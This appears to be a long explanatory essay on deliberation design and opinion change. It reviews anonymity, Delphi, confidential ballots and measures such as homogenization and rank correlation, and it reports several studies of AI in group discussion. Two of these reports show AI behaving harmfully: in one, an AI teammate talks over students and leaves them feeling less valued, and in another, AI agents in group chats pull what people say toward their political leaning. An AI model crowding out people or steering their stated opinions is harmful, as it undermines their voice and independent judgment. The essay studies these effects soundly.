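The researchers were glad that opinions had not moved, because they wanted to improve conversations without pushing anyone towards a position. They had designed the assistant to keep the content of each message, and their analysis found that the topics stayed the same, so it gave nobody a new argument. The experiment suggests that feeling understood does not by itself make people revise their views, at least on a subject as familiar to Americans as guns. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if someone felt understood and then heard something new, as the resident did.

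It was also a weak test of whether lowering the social risk of changing one's mind helps. The participants chatted anonymously with a stranger, so they had little face to lose. They exchanged about 12 messages on average, and only 44 percent of participants were in chats that reached the intended length.

In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), participants discussed Spritz, an AI mediator for group chats. They thought a suggestion from a non-judgmental AI could make conceding a point feel less like giving in to pressure than a direct request from a teammate would. These impressions of the design do not show that anyone conceded more.

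*GroupEnvoy* (2026) describes an AI that speaks on behalf of an opposing group. Everyone who used it said it was easier than they imagined meeting the other group directly would be. But everyone in the control group, whose contact was also indirect, said the same, so the ease may not be due to the AI. One participant worried that it could be too easy, and said there would be no point if the AI accommodated them by ignoring the differences between the groups. Designing an AI to do that would repeat the mistake of confusing safety with comfort.

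### An AI that joins the group

Argyle and colleagues' assistant was hidden from the partner, who saw only a message from the other person. An AI that joins the conversation under its own name also changes the group. *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, published by Nia Nixon and colleagues in July 2026, reports an experiment on how this affects the human members. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes the experiment in detail.

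Groups of undergraduates had about 18 minutes in a shared chat to decide whether to send rescuers to a climber stranded in a storm. Midway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings and had not registered a route. Seventeen groups had three students, and the other 16 had two students and an AI that the researchers had told to act as a team member.

The AI talked more than anyone else in all 16 of its groups, and its messages contained less new information than the students' did. Students in those groups picked up on their teammates' contributions about a third less than students in all-human groups (0.065 against 0.098 on the researchers' measure). Their contributions also had less influence on what others said. They reported a weaker sense of belonging, averaging 4.58 against 5.27, although the difference was only borderline statistically significant. They also felt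 less strongly that everyone had an equal voice. The more of the conversation the AI took up, the less valued the students felt, with a correlation of −0.52.

The obvious weakness is that the groups with an AI had one fewer human. Two people may build less rapport than three, and the experiment had no groups of two students without an AI to check this. But having fewer humans should have given each student more room to talk, and each talked less.

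The differences did not grow or shrink during the 18 minutes, so Nixon and her colleagues concluded that the negative effect was immediate. That left open whether it would last. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with different students, had 17 teams work with an AI teammate in weekly chats of about ten minutes over five weeks. This time the software limited the AI to roughly 30 percent of the turns. In nine teams, the AI challenged the group when members agreed too quickly. In the other eight, it invited quiet members to contribute and pointed out contributions the others had ignored, but it could not propose solutions or judge ideas.

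Students rated the supportive AI less helpful than the challenging one in every session. But teams with the supportive AI scored lower at first and higher by the end than teams with the challenging one on a questionnaire about whether teammates combined ideas, built on each other's points and dealt with disagreements. This fits the view, which Nixon and colleagues take from Edmondson, that psychological safety builds up as people repeatedly see the group welcome what they say. An organiser who relied on helpfulness ratings from a single session would probably have stopped using the supportive AI.

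The result is tentative because the researchers changed both versions of the AI after the first session, which may have helped one more than the other. They also had no all-human teams for comparison, so the supportive AI may only have done less harm than the challenging one. They did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

An AI in the conversation does not always crowd people out. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) cites a 2024 study of human teams that discussed their forecasts for a fantasy baseball contest. When the teams included "reactive" AI agents, which only respond to people, it was less common for a few members to dominate the discussion. How much an AI talks and whether it waits to be asked may matter more than whether it is present. How the group sees the AI may also matter. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI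 Teams* (2024) argues that an AI affects the bonds between the human members differently depending on whether they treat it as an insider or an outsider.

For a discussion like the one about the library, the simplest way to avoid these drawbacks is to keep the AI out of the group conversation. The Stanford platform prompts a silent participant on her own screen, which takes no time from anyone else, whereas the supportive AI encouraged people in front of the whole team. Neither of the Irvine experiments compared an AI that speaks in the group with one that sends the same prompts privately, so the advantage of private prompts is plausible but unproven.

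People who reveal a change of mind only in private lose a chance to learn how the group would respond. In Edmondson's account, members come to believe that mistakes are forgivable because they have seen teammates respond to them with interest and appreciation. Frazier and colleagues found that safety correlated more strongly with support from peers (0.57 among groups) than with good relations with leaders (0.39). If the resident confides her change of mind to an AI that passes on only an anonymous summary, she avoids the risk that her neighbours will think less of her. But she also never finds out whether they would have taken it well, and she will probably be just as wary at the next meeting.

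## Does hiding names or positions help people to change their minds?

A platform could hide four things from the resident's neighbours: who she is, what she thought at the start of the evening, what she thinks at the end, and that she has changed her mind. A design that hides one of these may still reveal the others, so it helps to distinguish them rather than treat them all as anonymity.

If the platform hides her name, she can argue for closure as Participant 7, take it back ten minutes later and still meet everyone at the shops without embarrassment. This is anonymity in the strict sense, because the other participants cannot tell who said what. She may still feel some awkwardness during the discussion, because the others can see that Participant 7 has backed down and she might care what they think of Participant 7.

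The platform could instead hide her opening position, for example by having a moderator ask everyone to hold back their verdicts until they have heard the arguments, so that she has nothing to retract. Or it could hide her final answer, as a secret ballot does. A secret ballot is confidential because her neighbours know who she is but not how she voted.

A participant's neighbours can spot a change of mind only if they know both her starting and final positions, so hiding either one hides the change. A platform can also hide the change by holding several rounds of voting and showing only the totals.

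### Confidential answers in deliberative polls

Participants in deliberative polls meet each other, although people often think the polls are anonymous. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, describes the first poll, which brought together a random sample of 301 British people in Manchester in April 1994 to discuss crime. Everyone in the small groups can see who is speaking, and broadcasters often show parts of the event on television, so the resident would have less privacy there than at her town meeting.

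Only the questionnaires are confidential, and the group never announces a verdict. *Making Deliberative Democracy Practical* (Fishkin, 2011) explains this choice by contrast with juries. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had argued that a group that favours one side of an issue tends to move further towards that side. If most people lean towards closing the library, they will probably leave more firmly in favour of closing it. Sunstein argued that this happens because people adjust to the positions of those around them, which he called social comparison, and because they hear more arguments for the side with more supporters.

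Fishkin thinks that requiring a group to reach a verdict makes social comparison worse, because everyone knows everyone else's position and feels pressure to produce a result. This is why participants answer a private questionnaire and moderators must not seek consensus. If the participants do agree, this will appear in their questionnaires, with less risk that some of them were only going along with the others.

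The results fit this reasoning. *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2005) reports that only about half of the small groups moved as Sunstein predicted. The spread of opinion within groups sometimes shrank and sometimes grew. But confidentiality may not be the cause, because the briefing material, experts and moderators also ensure that both sides get a hearing. Fishkin and Luskin say only that the "secret ballot" may limit social comparison, and they list the effect of less confidential answers as a question for further research.

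A Finnish experiment on nuclear power comes closer to isolating the effect of a secret vote. Maija Setälä, Kimmo Grönlund and Kaisa Herne had some groups decide by secret ballot and others write a common statement. *Small Differences that Matter* (Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville, 2014) reports that they found no systematic difference in how much opinions changed. The groups that wrote a statement learned more. So a secret vote may not make people change their minds more often. It could still affect whether people mean the answers they give, which can't be judged from how much their opinions changed.

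In *Insincere Deliberation and Democratic Failure* (1998), the economist Timur Kuran argued that advocates of deliberative polling overlook the main problem, which is the social pressure that discourages people from speaking honestly. He thought that new opportunities for dialogue would achieve little without institutions that protect dissenters and a political ethic that rewards candour. He had already developed the idea of preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. People can also misrepresent what they know for the same reason.

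Falsified knowledge is the more serious problem for a deliberative poll. If the neighbour is too embarrassed to mention that he applies for benefits on the library's computers, the resident will sincerely vote to close it. Confidentiality protects her answer, but his silence has already affected it.

What people say aloud seems to matter for what they later answer in private. In the online polls that Goyal and colleagues studied, support voiced in the discussion strongly predicted opinion change, especially when speakers justified their views well. An argument's novelty made no significant difference. These are correlations, and some speakers may have voiced support for a view they were already moving towards.

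Fishkin and Luskin partly answer Kuran by having moderators make sure that every major argument in the briefing document comes up. A point that nobody dares to make can therefore still be discussed if the document includes it. The people who write the document would probably include the heating bill, but they might not know who uses the computers.

Confidentiality also can't hide individual votes when the result is known to be unanimous. Elster notes in *Publicity and Secrecy in Juries* that a guilty verdict that requires unanimity shows how every juror voted. Similarly, a platform that lets people endorse a group statement in private reveals each person's choice if it then announces that all twelve members accepted it.

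### Holding back opening positions

Baccaro and colleagues tested what happens when participants do not have to state a position at the start. In March 2012 they brought 122 students together in Geneva, over two evenings, to discuss whether foreigners who had lived there legally for at least eight years should be able to vote and stand for office. At the time, about 40 percent of Geneva's legally resident adults had no vote in cantonal or federal elections, and an assembly was rewriting the canton's constitution. Of the students, 56 percent were Swiss and the rest were foreign.

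The researchers randomly assigned the students to three formats, with four groups of nine to eleven people in each. The groups talked for about 75 minutes. They had no briefing material and no experts, because the researchers wanted to isolate the effect of discussion, and the moderators only managed requests to speak. The formats differed in how the moderator opened the session:

- **Position taken.** He asked the students to state a position in their first speech and justify it.
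- **No position taken.** He asked them to introduce themselves and not to take a stance yet.
- **Reflection first.** He asked them to begin with the values, principles and facts that might matter, and said that after about 40 minutes he would ask for a stance and a justification.

Before and after the discussion, each student answered six questions about foreigners' political rights on a scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged the answers. The students began fairly favourable, averaging 6.3. They also answered eleven factual questions. The researchers classified all 1,361 contributions to the discussions.

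The researchers expected that taking a position at the start would make students less likely to change their minds. Students might fear losing face if they did, and having justified a view, they might pay more attention to whatever supported it. The researchers hoped that reflecting first would help students argue well and keep an open mind.

| | No position taken | Position taken | Reflection first |
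|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of opinion change, in either direction | 1.83 | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| Average change in support for foreigners' rights | −1.37 | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| Gain in factual knowledge | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Contributions that offered a relevant consideration | 81% | 91% | 81% |
| Contributions with no real content | 16% | 7% | 15% |
| Contributions that argued for extending rights | 2% | 13% | 8% |
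| Effect of one extra point in the other members' opening opinion | 1.14 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

Students' opinions changed most when nobody had to take a position at the start. Most of the change was in one direction, and average support for foreigners' rights fell by nearly a quarter. These students did not measurably improve their knowledge of the subject, while students in both other formats did. They also made more empty contributions than the students who began with a position.

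The last row of the table shows group influence, measured by how well the median opening opinion of the other members predicted a student's own change. When students took no position, this median predicted the change strongly. In the researchers' model, a student whose groupmates started at a median of 6 would lose about 2 points, and one whose groupmates started at 9 would gain about 1.4. In the other two formats, the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant. Baccaro and colleagues suspect pressure to conform, and conclude that there may be a trade-off between opinion change and good deliberation.

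The estimates of group influence are uncertain. Members of the same group had nearly the same companions, so the estimate for each format depends largely on a comparison of four groups, and one persuasive speaker could have produced much of the pattern. Conformity also cannot explain the whole fall in support. If students had simply moved towards their companions, those whose companions started at 6 would have ended up near 6, but the model estimates that they finished well below that on average.

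Commitment might explain part of the difference. Students who had to take a position argued for extending rights far more often, in rooms where almost half the people were foreign. A student who had told foreign classmates that they deserved a vote would find it awkward to take that back. The final questionnaire did not require anyone to announce a change of mind, but the students had just signed recommendation forms, alone or with others, and that may have held some of them to what they had said. The stable opinions in these groups could therefore reflect either conviction or a wish to save face.

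A reviewer of the study suggested instead that the students who moved most might have become more open and would reflect later. The researchers could not follow them up, but they checked the recommendation forms, which had space for remarks. The groups with no opening position wrote 10 remarks on 10 forms, the groups with an opening position wrote 7 on 12, and the reflection-first groups wrote 17 on 17. The number of remarks is a rough measure of reflection, but it gives no evidence that the students who moved most had reflected most. The reflection-first students agreed on a common recommendation less often and wrote more remarks.

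Opinion change in the groups that reflected first was not statistically distinguishable from that in the groups that began with positions, and their discussions contained more empty contributions. Baccaro and colleagues suspect that a moderator's request is not enough to make people reflect. Still, participants who reflected first did learn, and the format would suit the resident because she would hear about the computers before she had told anyone that the library should close.

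The Geneva results are compatible with Deutsch and Gerard's, whose students followed a wrong majority more often when they had written nothing down.

### The Delphi method

The Delphi method is the oldest well-known procedure for letting people revise their views without embarrassment. It comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the United States Air Force. Sackman, who later wrote a critical report on the method for RAND, dates it to the late 1940s. Its users wanted the combined judgment of a group of experts without the drawbacks of a committee, which Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, lists as domineering personalities, the wish for the group's approval and reluctance to change a publicly expressed opinion.

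Delphi removes the meeting. Brown explains the procedure with the question of how many people there would be in the world in the year 2000:

1. Each expert privately estimates the number and rates their own competence on the question from 1 to 4.
2. The organisers send everyone the median estimate and the range that contains the middle half of the answers. The experts reconsider, revise their estimates if they wish, and give reasons.
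3. The organisers send out the new figures with a summary of the reasons for high and low estimates, such as better medicine or wider use of birth control. The experts say which reasons they find unconvincing, and why.
4. The organisers circulate these criticisms, and the experts give a final estimate. The median of the final estimates is the group's answer.

An expert who moves from ten billion to six billion does not have to tell anyone except the organisers. Experts are also invited to revise their answers in every round, which makes revision a normal part of the task. In *Delphi Process*, Brown anticipated online platforms, expecting that within a few years each expert might have a console connected to a computer that would process the answers and send back the results.

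*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that when estimates in a Delphi study start far apart, they usually converge from round to round. In an early study, around 1952, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce munitions output by a given amount. Over five questionnaires, the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest fell from about 100 to about 3.

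Convergence shows that experts will revise their answers when they can do so without losing face, but not that they revise them for good reasons. RAND tested this in 1964 on its own staff, using almanac questions with known numerical answers. Some people answered four times, with feedback between rounds, while a control group answered twice without feedback. Those who received feedback agreed more closely at the end, but their group estimates were no more accurate than the control group's second answers. The control group's answers also converged without feedback, as did those of Goyal and colleagues' control groups.

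Robert Campbell found that Delphi groups made more accurate forecasts than groups using ordinary discussion. He divided students in two graduate seminars on business forecasting into groups and had them predict 16 economic series for the first quarter of 1966. Some groups could talk freely and used conventional methods, while the others answered four Delphi questionnaires over six weeks. The result is some evidence that people think better when they don't have to defend themselves in front of others, although the questionnaires may also have helped by making students work on the problem repeatedly.

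### Drifting towards a majority nobody can see

Delphi hides who holds each opinion but tells everyone where most opinions lie. Someone who then changes an answer might be responding to the size of the majority or to signs that other people are expert or confident. Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) examine these influences in *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures*. They are hard to separate in ordinary use because the majority is often right and moving towards it is often sensible.

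Researchers can isolate the majority's influence by inventing a majority, as Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer did in an experiment published in 1975. Their participants rated nine goals, such as safety and low environmental impact, for an imaginary transport project on a nine-point scale. After the first round, the researchers falsified the feedback on the goal of keeping construction and operating costs down, which they had chosen because the participants already largely agreed about it. The participants saw a distribution of ratings with a markedly different average and no written reasons for it.

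In the next round, some of them moved towards the false average. They did not generally ignore it or exaggerate their ratings in the other direction to pull the average back. Nobody knew who had given which rating, so they had no face to protect, and they had heard no new argument. Most of the shift disappeared in the third round, after they had seen genuine feedback again, but a small part remained to the end.

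The experiment was small and had no comparison group that received honest feedback on the same goal throughout. It also concerned priorities, on which a person may reasonably give some weight to what others want. But later work suggests the same thing. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* found substantial social influence among group members who answered multiple-choice questions repeatedly, even though they saw only a summary of each other's answers between rounds. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright reviewed the social psychology and concluded that some normative and informational pressure towards consensus remains in Delphi. They also warn that panellists may treat another person's confidence as a mark of status, although it is not a reliable sign of expertise.

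Much of this influence is probably informational, in Deutsch and Gerard's sense. Other people's answers are a decent reason to revise an estimate of the world's population, but a poorer reason to change one's mind about the library, because the resident learns nothing about who uses the computers from how many neighbours favour closure. If she votes with them anyway, that falls short of belief revision, even if she sincerely believes her new answer.

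*Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, by Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), examines what makes people change their opinions for the better. In an earlier RAND experiment, reported in *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) asked people 20 general-knowledge questions and varied what they saw before they could revise their answers. Adding more detailed statistics about how a person's answer compared with the group's did not make the answers more accurate. Adding one relevant fact did, and people also changed more of their answers. This suggests that an anonymous procedure can produce many good revisions, provided that it gives people relevant information as well as group statistics.

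### Anonymous discussion online

*An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information on social media* (2025) suggests that anonymous comments could sway the resident even though she has no idea who wrote them. A nationally representative American sample looked at ten Rorschach inkblots and chose one of four opinions about each. They then chose again, some without new information and others after receiving information that, in some conditions, included anonymous comments in favour of particular opinions. The comments influenced up to half of the choices. People who had been less confident the first time changed more of their answers.

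The researchers used inkblots so that participants would have no existing biases. This also meant that participants had little reason to stick to their answers and little face to lose by changing them. People who have argued about their town's library for years would presumably change their minds less. The experiment included no comments from named people, so it cannot show whether names would have made the comments more or less persuasive.

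An older theory in social psychology held that people in anonymous crowds lose their inhibitions and stop following norms. In 1998 Tom Postmes and Russell Spears combined the results of 60 studies and found little support for it. Anonymous people tended to follow the norms of their particular situation, sometimes more closely than identifiable people did.

Spears, Postmes and their colleagues explain this through social identity. People who meet face to face notice individual differences, such as one person's accent and another's nervousness. People who cannot see each other notice fewer of these differences, so if something reminds them that they belong to a common group, they are more likely to think of themselves and everyone else as members of it. The group's norms then influence them more. In a 1990 experiment by Spears, Martin Lea and Stephen Lee, small groups of students discussed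 issues by computer. Their opinions moved furthest towards the group norm when they could not see each other and the researchers had emphasised their group membership. Hiding the students from each other did not have this effect when the researchers emphasised their individuality instead.

In a later experiment, Postmes, Spears and others subtly primed groups with a norm of either efficiency or concern for others before an online discussion. Of the anonymous and identifiable groups, only the anonymous ones followed the norm. When the researchers primed only some members of an anonymous group, the other members picked up the norm from them.

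These experiments involved students and brief discussions, and they measured conformity to a norm more than whether people gave up a settled opinion. Even so, organisers have reason to be careful about what an anonymous platform displays. Suppose the resident logs in and sees herself as an unnamed dot on a map, in the cluster for closure rather than the one against. Nobody can embarrass her for leaving that cluster. But she can also see that she belongs to a side, and if Postmes and Spears are right, she may feel more loyal to it than she would in a room of people she knows, where her allies include a man she can't stand.

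### What each kind of hiding does

If the resident has not yet spoken, hiding her opening position will probably do the most to help her change her mind, because she will have no public position to retract. The Geneva experiment is the most direct evidence for this, though it had only 12 groups. It also suggests that organisers who remove the commitment to an opening position should replace it with something else, such as facts to discuss, so that participants don't rely only on the mood of the group.

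Once a participant has argued for closing the library in front of her neighbours, a platform cannot make them forget it, so hiding her final vote is more useful. She can then vote to keep the library open without explaining herself, or vote to close it even if everyone else has come round to keeping it. The Finnish comparison gives no sign that secret votes increase opinion change. Their main benefit is that the organiser can be more confident that people mean the answers they give.

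Hiding a participant's name protects her from possible repercussions after the discussion. It suits subjects on which people fear looking disloyal to their own side, and it may be the only way to get the neighbour to talk about applying for benefits. It does less to protect her judgment during the discussion, because a majority could still sway her even if its members were anonymous.

All of these measures limit what the neighbours learn about the resident, but they don't address the drift in the Delphi studies, which came from what participants learned about the group. A platform that hid every name and vote could still pull her towards the majority by showing her a chart of the room's opinions before she had made up her mind. To avoid this, it could show her the arguments first and the chart only after she had answered. In RAND's 1964 experiment, the people who never saw such figures agreed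 less with one another, but their answers were just as accurate.

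## How can belief revision be told from outward agreement?

Suppose the town meeting ends with a form, and the resident ticks the box for keeping the library open. The organiser cannot tell from the tick whether she has revised her belief or only agreed outwardly. But he can ask for her opinion in private, find out what she has learned and why she changed her position, and ask her again some months later. With a whole group, he can also compare participants with people who stayed at home, and check whether opinions changed order or only drew closer together. Any of these tests can mislead him, but mostly in different ways.

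### Private ratings beside public statements

The most direct test compares a person's private rating before the discussion, what they say in front of others, and their private rating afterwards. Suppose the scale runs from 0 (close the library) to 10 (keep it open). If a resident privately answers 1, speaks up for the library at the meeting and then privately answers 1 again, she has agreed only outwardly. If her second answer is 6, her view has probably changed.

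An experiment with group chats illustrates how much depends on that last rating. Dolan (2026), in *People shift their political opinions to match the room in small group chats*, reports that people took more conservative positions in conservative-leaning chats than in liberal-leaning ones. Cleone Mitsui and Yuta Kawamura of Osaka Metropolitan University ran the experiment, which Actu Alt Plus' *Chat de groupe* (2026) describes. They asked 360 Americans to imagine that they had just joined a company and that three colleagues had invited them to an informal chat. A colleague would raise a subject, give an opinion and ask the newcomer for theirs. The subjects were guns, immigration, abortion, compulsory childhood vaccination and teaching about gender in primary schools. The colleagues were AI agents that kept to either liberal or conservative positions, and the participants knew from the start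 that they were talking to AI.

A language model, GPT-5.2, then scored the position each participant had expressed, from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). The average was +0.21 in the conservative chats and −0.56 in the liberal ones, a gap of nearly a fifth of the scale. In a second experiment, participants rated their own ideology before the chat. Adjusted for these ratings, the averages were +0.12 and −0.38. Participants' own ideology explained 22 percent of the variation in the positions they expressed, and the leaning of the chat explained 4 percent.

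Mitsui and Kawamura assigned people to the chats at random, so the gap must come from the chats. But the scores cover only what people wrote, so they cannot show whether private views also changed. Dolan plausibly takes the findings to suggest that people do not always say what they privately believe. Some participants may also have found a colleague's argument about vaccination convincing. Because participants were playing a part, some may have written what they thought a tactful new employee would write. Private ratings of the same five subjects, before and after the chat, would help separate these possibilities.

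Psychologists distinguish compliance (going along with others) from conversion (a change of belief). Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, treat them as separate processes in a controlled experiment in which 127 people interacted with groups of AI agents. This separation is sensible because counting how often people end up agreeing with the AI would not show which had occurred.

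Private ratings also have weaknesses. People answer less honestly when they trust the organiser less, and a resident who suspects that the council can trace her form may fill it in as if her neighbours were reading it. She may also want to be consistent with herself, like Deutsch and Gerard's students who wrote on erasable pads, and give the library a higher private rating to match what she said aloud.

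The harder problem is that people can sincerely come to believe something without having a reason for it. A private rating would correctly record that the Delphi participants who drifted towards a falsified average had changed their minds, but not that they had heard no argument. The organiser also needs to ask people about the question itself. If they only rate a draft statement, as they do with the Habermas Machine, they may like the wording without having changed their view.

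### What people learned and what they can explain

An organiser can't tell from a rating alone whether a change rests on reasons. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, distinguish a person's attitude to a policy, which is a point on a scale, from the thinking that supports it, which can be more or less complex, accurate and balanced between the two sides. Two people may both give the library a 6, one because she has weighed the heating bill against the computers and the other because 6 seemed a safe number.

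One way to tell belief revision from outward agreement is to give participants a factual quiz before and after the event, as in the Geneva experiment. But a quiz mainly measures accuracy. A resident could learn a lot about heating costs and nothing about who uses the building, and she would then score higher but have a more lopsided understanding of the issue.

Quizzes also cover only what their authors thought to ask. If the organiser asked only about the library's budget, the resident would get the same score as before, even though she had learned the fact that changed her mind. Some people revise their views without learning any facts. They may realise that they care more about neighbours without a computer than about a slightly lower tax bill, and a quiz would not detect that change.

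The organiser could ask her why she changed her position. If she mentions the computers, and the transcript contains the neighbour's remark about them, that is fairly good evidence that the remark influenced her. It isn't conclusive, because people can repeat an argument they have just heard without being persuaded by it, and someone who gave in to group pressure would probably rather cite the computers than admit it. Other people are persuaded by a good reason but can't put it into words. Asking her for the best argument against her new position may reveal more. She made the case for closure herself, and if she can explain why it no longer convinces her, she has probably weighed the two sides.

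Asking for reasons may influence people's answers to later surveys, because a resident who writes a paragraph in favour of the library commits herself a little further to that position.

### Asking again later

A follow-up survey tests whether a change lasts. In Argyle and colleagues' study of gun-law chats, participants' greater respect for opponents had apparently faded by the follow-up.

A change of mind can be real and still fade. The resident might be persuaded and then spend three months hearing about the heating bill from her husband, or she might forget the argument and remember only vaguely that she once had a reason. A change can also last for bad reasons. If she announced her support for the library in front of everyone, she may go on supporting it to avoid looking foolish by switching back.

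Follow-ups are also expensive, and some people don't answer them. Those who do may be the ones who enjoyed the event or care most about the subject, so an organiser who compares everybody's first answers with the follow-up answers is comparing two different groups.

### Why a fall in disagreement proves nothing by itself

Organisers can easily calculate how far a group's opinions have drawn together, and it is tempting to present the figure as evidence that people listened to one another. Luskin and colleagues explain why this doesn't follow. They distinguish two ways in which a discussion can change opinions:

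- **Social dynamics.** People seek approval and avoid disagreement, and some of them are less articulate or less assertive than others, or get less of a hearing.
- **Weighing the merits.** People consider the arguments and evidence with an open mind, and move closer to the opinion they would hold if they had unlimited information and time to think.

Social dynamics should usually narrow the spread of opinion within a group. They should also push the average opinion towards the nearer extreme, and towards the opinions of members who are men, better educated or better off. Weighing the merits can widen or narrow the spread, depending on what people were like beforehand.

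Suppose most of the town has never thought about the library, and nearly everyone starts at 5 because it is the middle of the scale. After a good discussion, those most concerned about taxes might move to 2, and those most concerned about people without computers might move to 9. They would disagree more than before, and they would all have thought harder. If the town instead started in two camps that had each heard only their own side, a good discussion would probably bring them closer together. But a timid group that wanted to go home could reduce disagreement just as much by settling on 5.

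Luskin and colleagues measure the change with a simple formula:

H = s₁ − s₂

Homogenization, H, is s₁ − s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the group's opinions before and after the discussion. The standard deviation measures how far opinions typically lie from the group's average. It is the square root of the average squared distance from that average. Luskin and colleagues put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, so H can be at most 0.5. That would happen if half the group started at 0 and half at 1, and everyone finished in the same place. H is negative when opinions spread out.

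Luskin and colleagues applied this to 21 deliberative polls, which gave them 2,601 cases, each a small group discussing one issue. Opinions within groups did not routinely or strongly homogenize, nor did they routinely or strongly move towards the nearer extreme or the views of the socially advantaged. They did tend to converge slightly. Luskin and colleagues think weighing the merits would produce this if life outside the discussion pushes people apart slightly more than ignorance and inattention keep them near the middle.

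That explanation is hard to check, because nobody can observe what a person would think with unlimited information and time. The small average could also result from two larger effects that cancel out, with social pressure narrowing the spread in the same groups where good arguments were widening it. Still, if social pressure had been the main force in these polls, the spread should have fallen clearly and repeatedly across the 2,601 cases, and it didn't.

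The result may not hold in other formats. Luskin and colleagues stress that homogenization depends on how organisers design the event, and groups that must agree on a joint text might converge much more than those in a deliberative poll.

### Counting who changed places

A group's spread leaves out who ended up where. Goyal and colleagues therefore measure opinion mixing, which is the degree to which deliberation reorders who stands where on a question. Suppose five people rate the library before and after a discussion, and the resident is the one who starts at 1. The discussion could go in two ways:

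| | Before | After, case A | After, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Second person | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Third person | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Fourth person | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Fifth person | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation, on a 0–1 scale | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Homogenization | – | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Rank correlation with the first ratings | – | 1 | 0 |

The final ratings in both cases are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so any statistic that uses only this list is the same. In case A, everyone has moved halfway to the average. The resident is still the keenest on closure and the fifth person is still the keenest on the library. In case B, the resident and the fourth person have both switched sides. The fourth person was fairly keen on the library and now leans towards closing it.

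The last row gives Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (the Greek letter tau). To calculate it, take every possible pair of people and check whether the second survey puts them in the same order as the first:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

Five people make ten pairs. In case A, all ten pairs kept their order, so τ is 10/10, or 1. In case B, the resident moved from below the second, fourth and fifth people to above them, and the third person moved from below the fourth and fifth to above them. Five pairs reversed and five kept their order, so τ is 0. The more pairs reverse, the lower τ is, down to −1 if all ten do.

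We would expect case A if people were simply edging towards one another, but case B is hard to explain that way. However, people can also revise their beliefs without any reordering. If the neighbour's point about the computers had persuaded all five people equally, and each had moved one point towards keeping the library, their order would be unchanged and τ would be 1, although everyone had revised their view for a good reason.

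### Noise and the control group

Reordering can also come from people who answer carelessly. Someone with no firm opinion might choose 6 on one day and 4 on another, and so change rank relative to several other people, without having thought about the question in between. To know how much reordering comes from this, an organiser needs a control group that answers the same questions twice without taking part in the deliberation.

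Goyal and colleagues had control groups for two online polls held with Meta. The first, in 2022, covered bullying and safety in virtual worlds and drew participants from 32 countries. The second, in 2023, covered generative AI. Both used the Stanford platform, and participants rated proposals from 0 to 10.

| | 2022, participants | 2022, controls | 2023, participants | 2023, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
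| People who answered both surveys | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Median rank correlation | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |

Participants' opinions mixed more than the controls' on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of the 44 in 2023. The same people answered all the questions in each poll, so these 110 results are not independent, but the pattern appeared in both polls.

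The difference is modest. A rank correlation of 0.296 means that about 65 percent of pairs in the control group kept their order, compared with about 62 percent among the participants, whose correlation was 0.248. In 2023 the figures were roughly 69 and 66 percent. Most of the reordering seen among participants therefore also occurred in the control group, whose members had only filled in the same survey twice. Some of this reordering comes from how the correlation is calculated. Thousands of people answering on an eleven-point scale often give identical answers, and Goyal and colleagues break these ties by adding a tiny random amount to each person's ratings, the same amount both times. When two people tie in one survey but not the other, they have an even chance of being counted as having kept their order.

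The third row of the table shows the variance, another measure of spread. In 2022, disagreement on the typical question fell more in the control group, which had discussed nothing, than among the participants who had deliberated. An organiser who had surveyed only the participants might have credited the discussion with bringing people together, when it seems to have kept some of them apart. On 28 questions the participants ended up more divided than they began, which almost never happened in the control group.

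Shifts away from extreme opinions are just as easy to misread. People who start near the ends of a scale tend to move towards the middle even without hearing the other side, because someone who chose 10 more or less by accident can only stay there or come down. This can be mistaken for the moderating effect of deliberation. Goyal and colleagues measure this softening by how strongly a person's first rating predicts a move in the opposite direction. The result would be about 0.71 if everybody answered both surveys at random. In 2022 it was 0.59 for the participants and 0.58 for the controls, so the participants softened hardly more than the controls did. The gap was a little wider in 2023, at 0.56 against 0.53.

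Goyal and colleagues conclude that deliberation leads people to genuinely reconsider their positions instead of drifting together. The extra mixing in participants' rank order is good evidence against everyone drifting in step, but weaker evidence against conformity within each small discussion group, because the researchers calculated the rank correlation across all the participants in a poll.

Suppose one room of three people starts at 4, 6 and 8, and another at 1, 3 and 5. If everyone moves halfway towards their own room's average, the first room finishes at 5, 6 and 7 and the second at 2, 3 and 4. The order within each room stays the same, but the person who started at 4 is now above the person in the other room who started at 5, so τ for all six is about 0.87 instead of 1. With thousands of people in many rooms, conformity alone could change the overall ranking a good deal.

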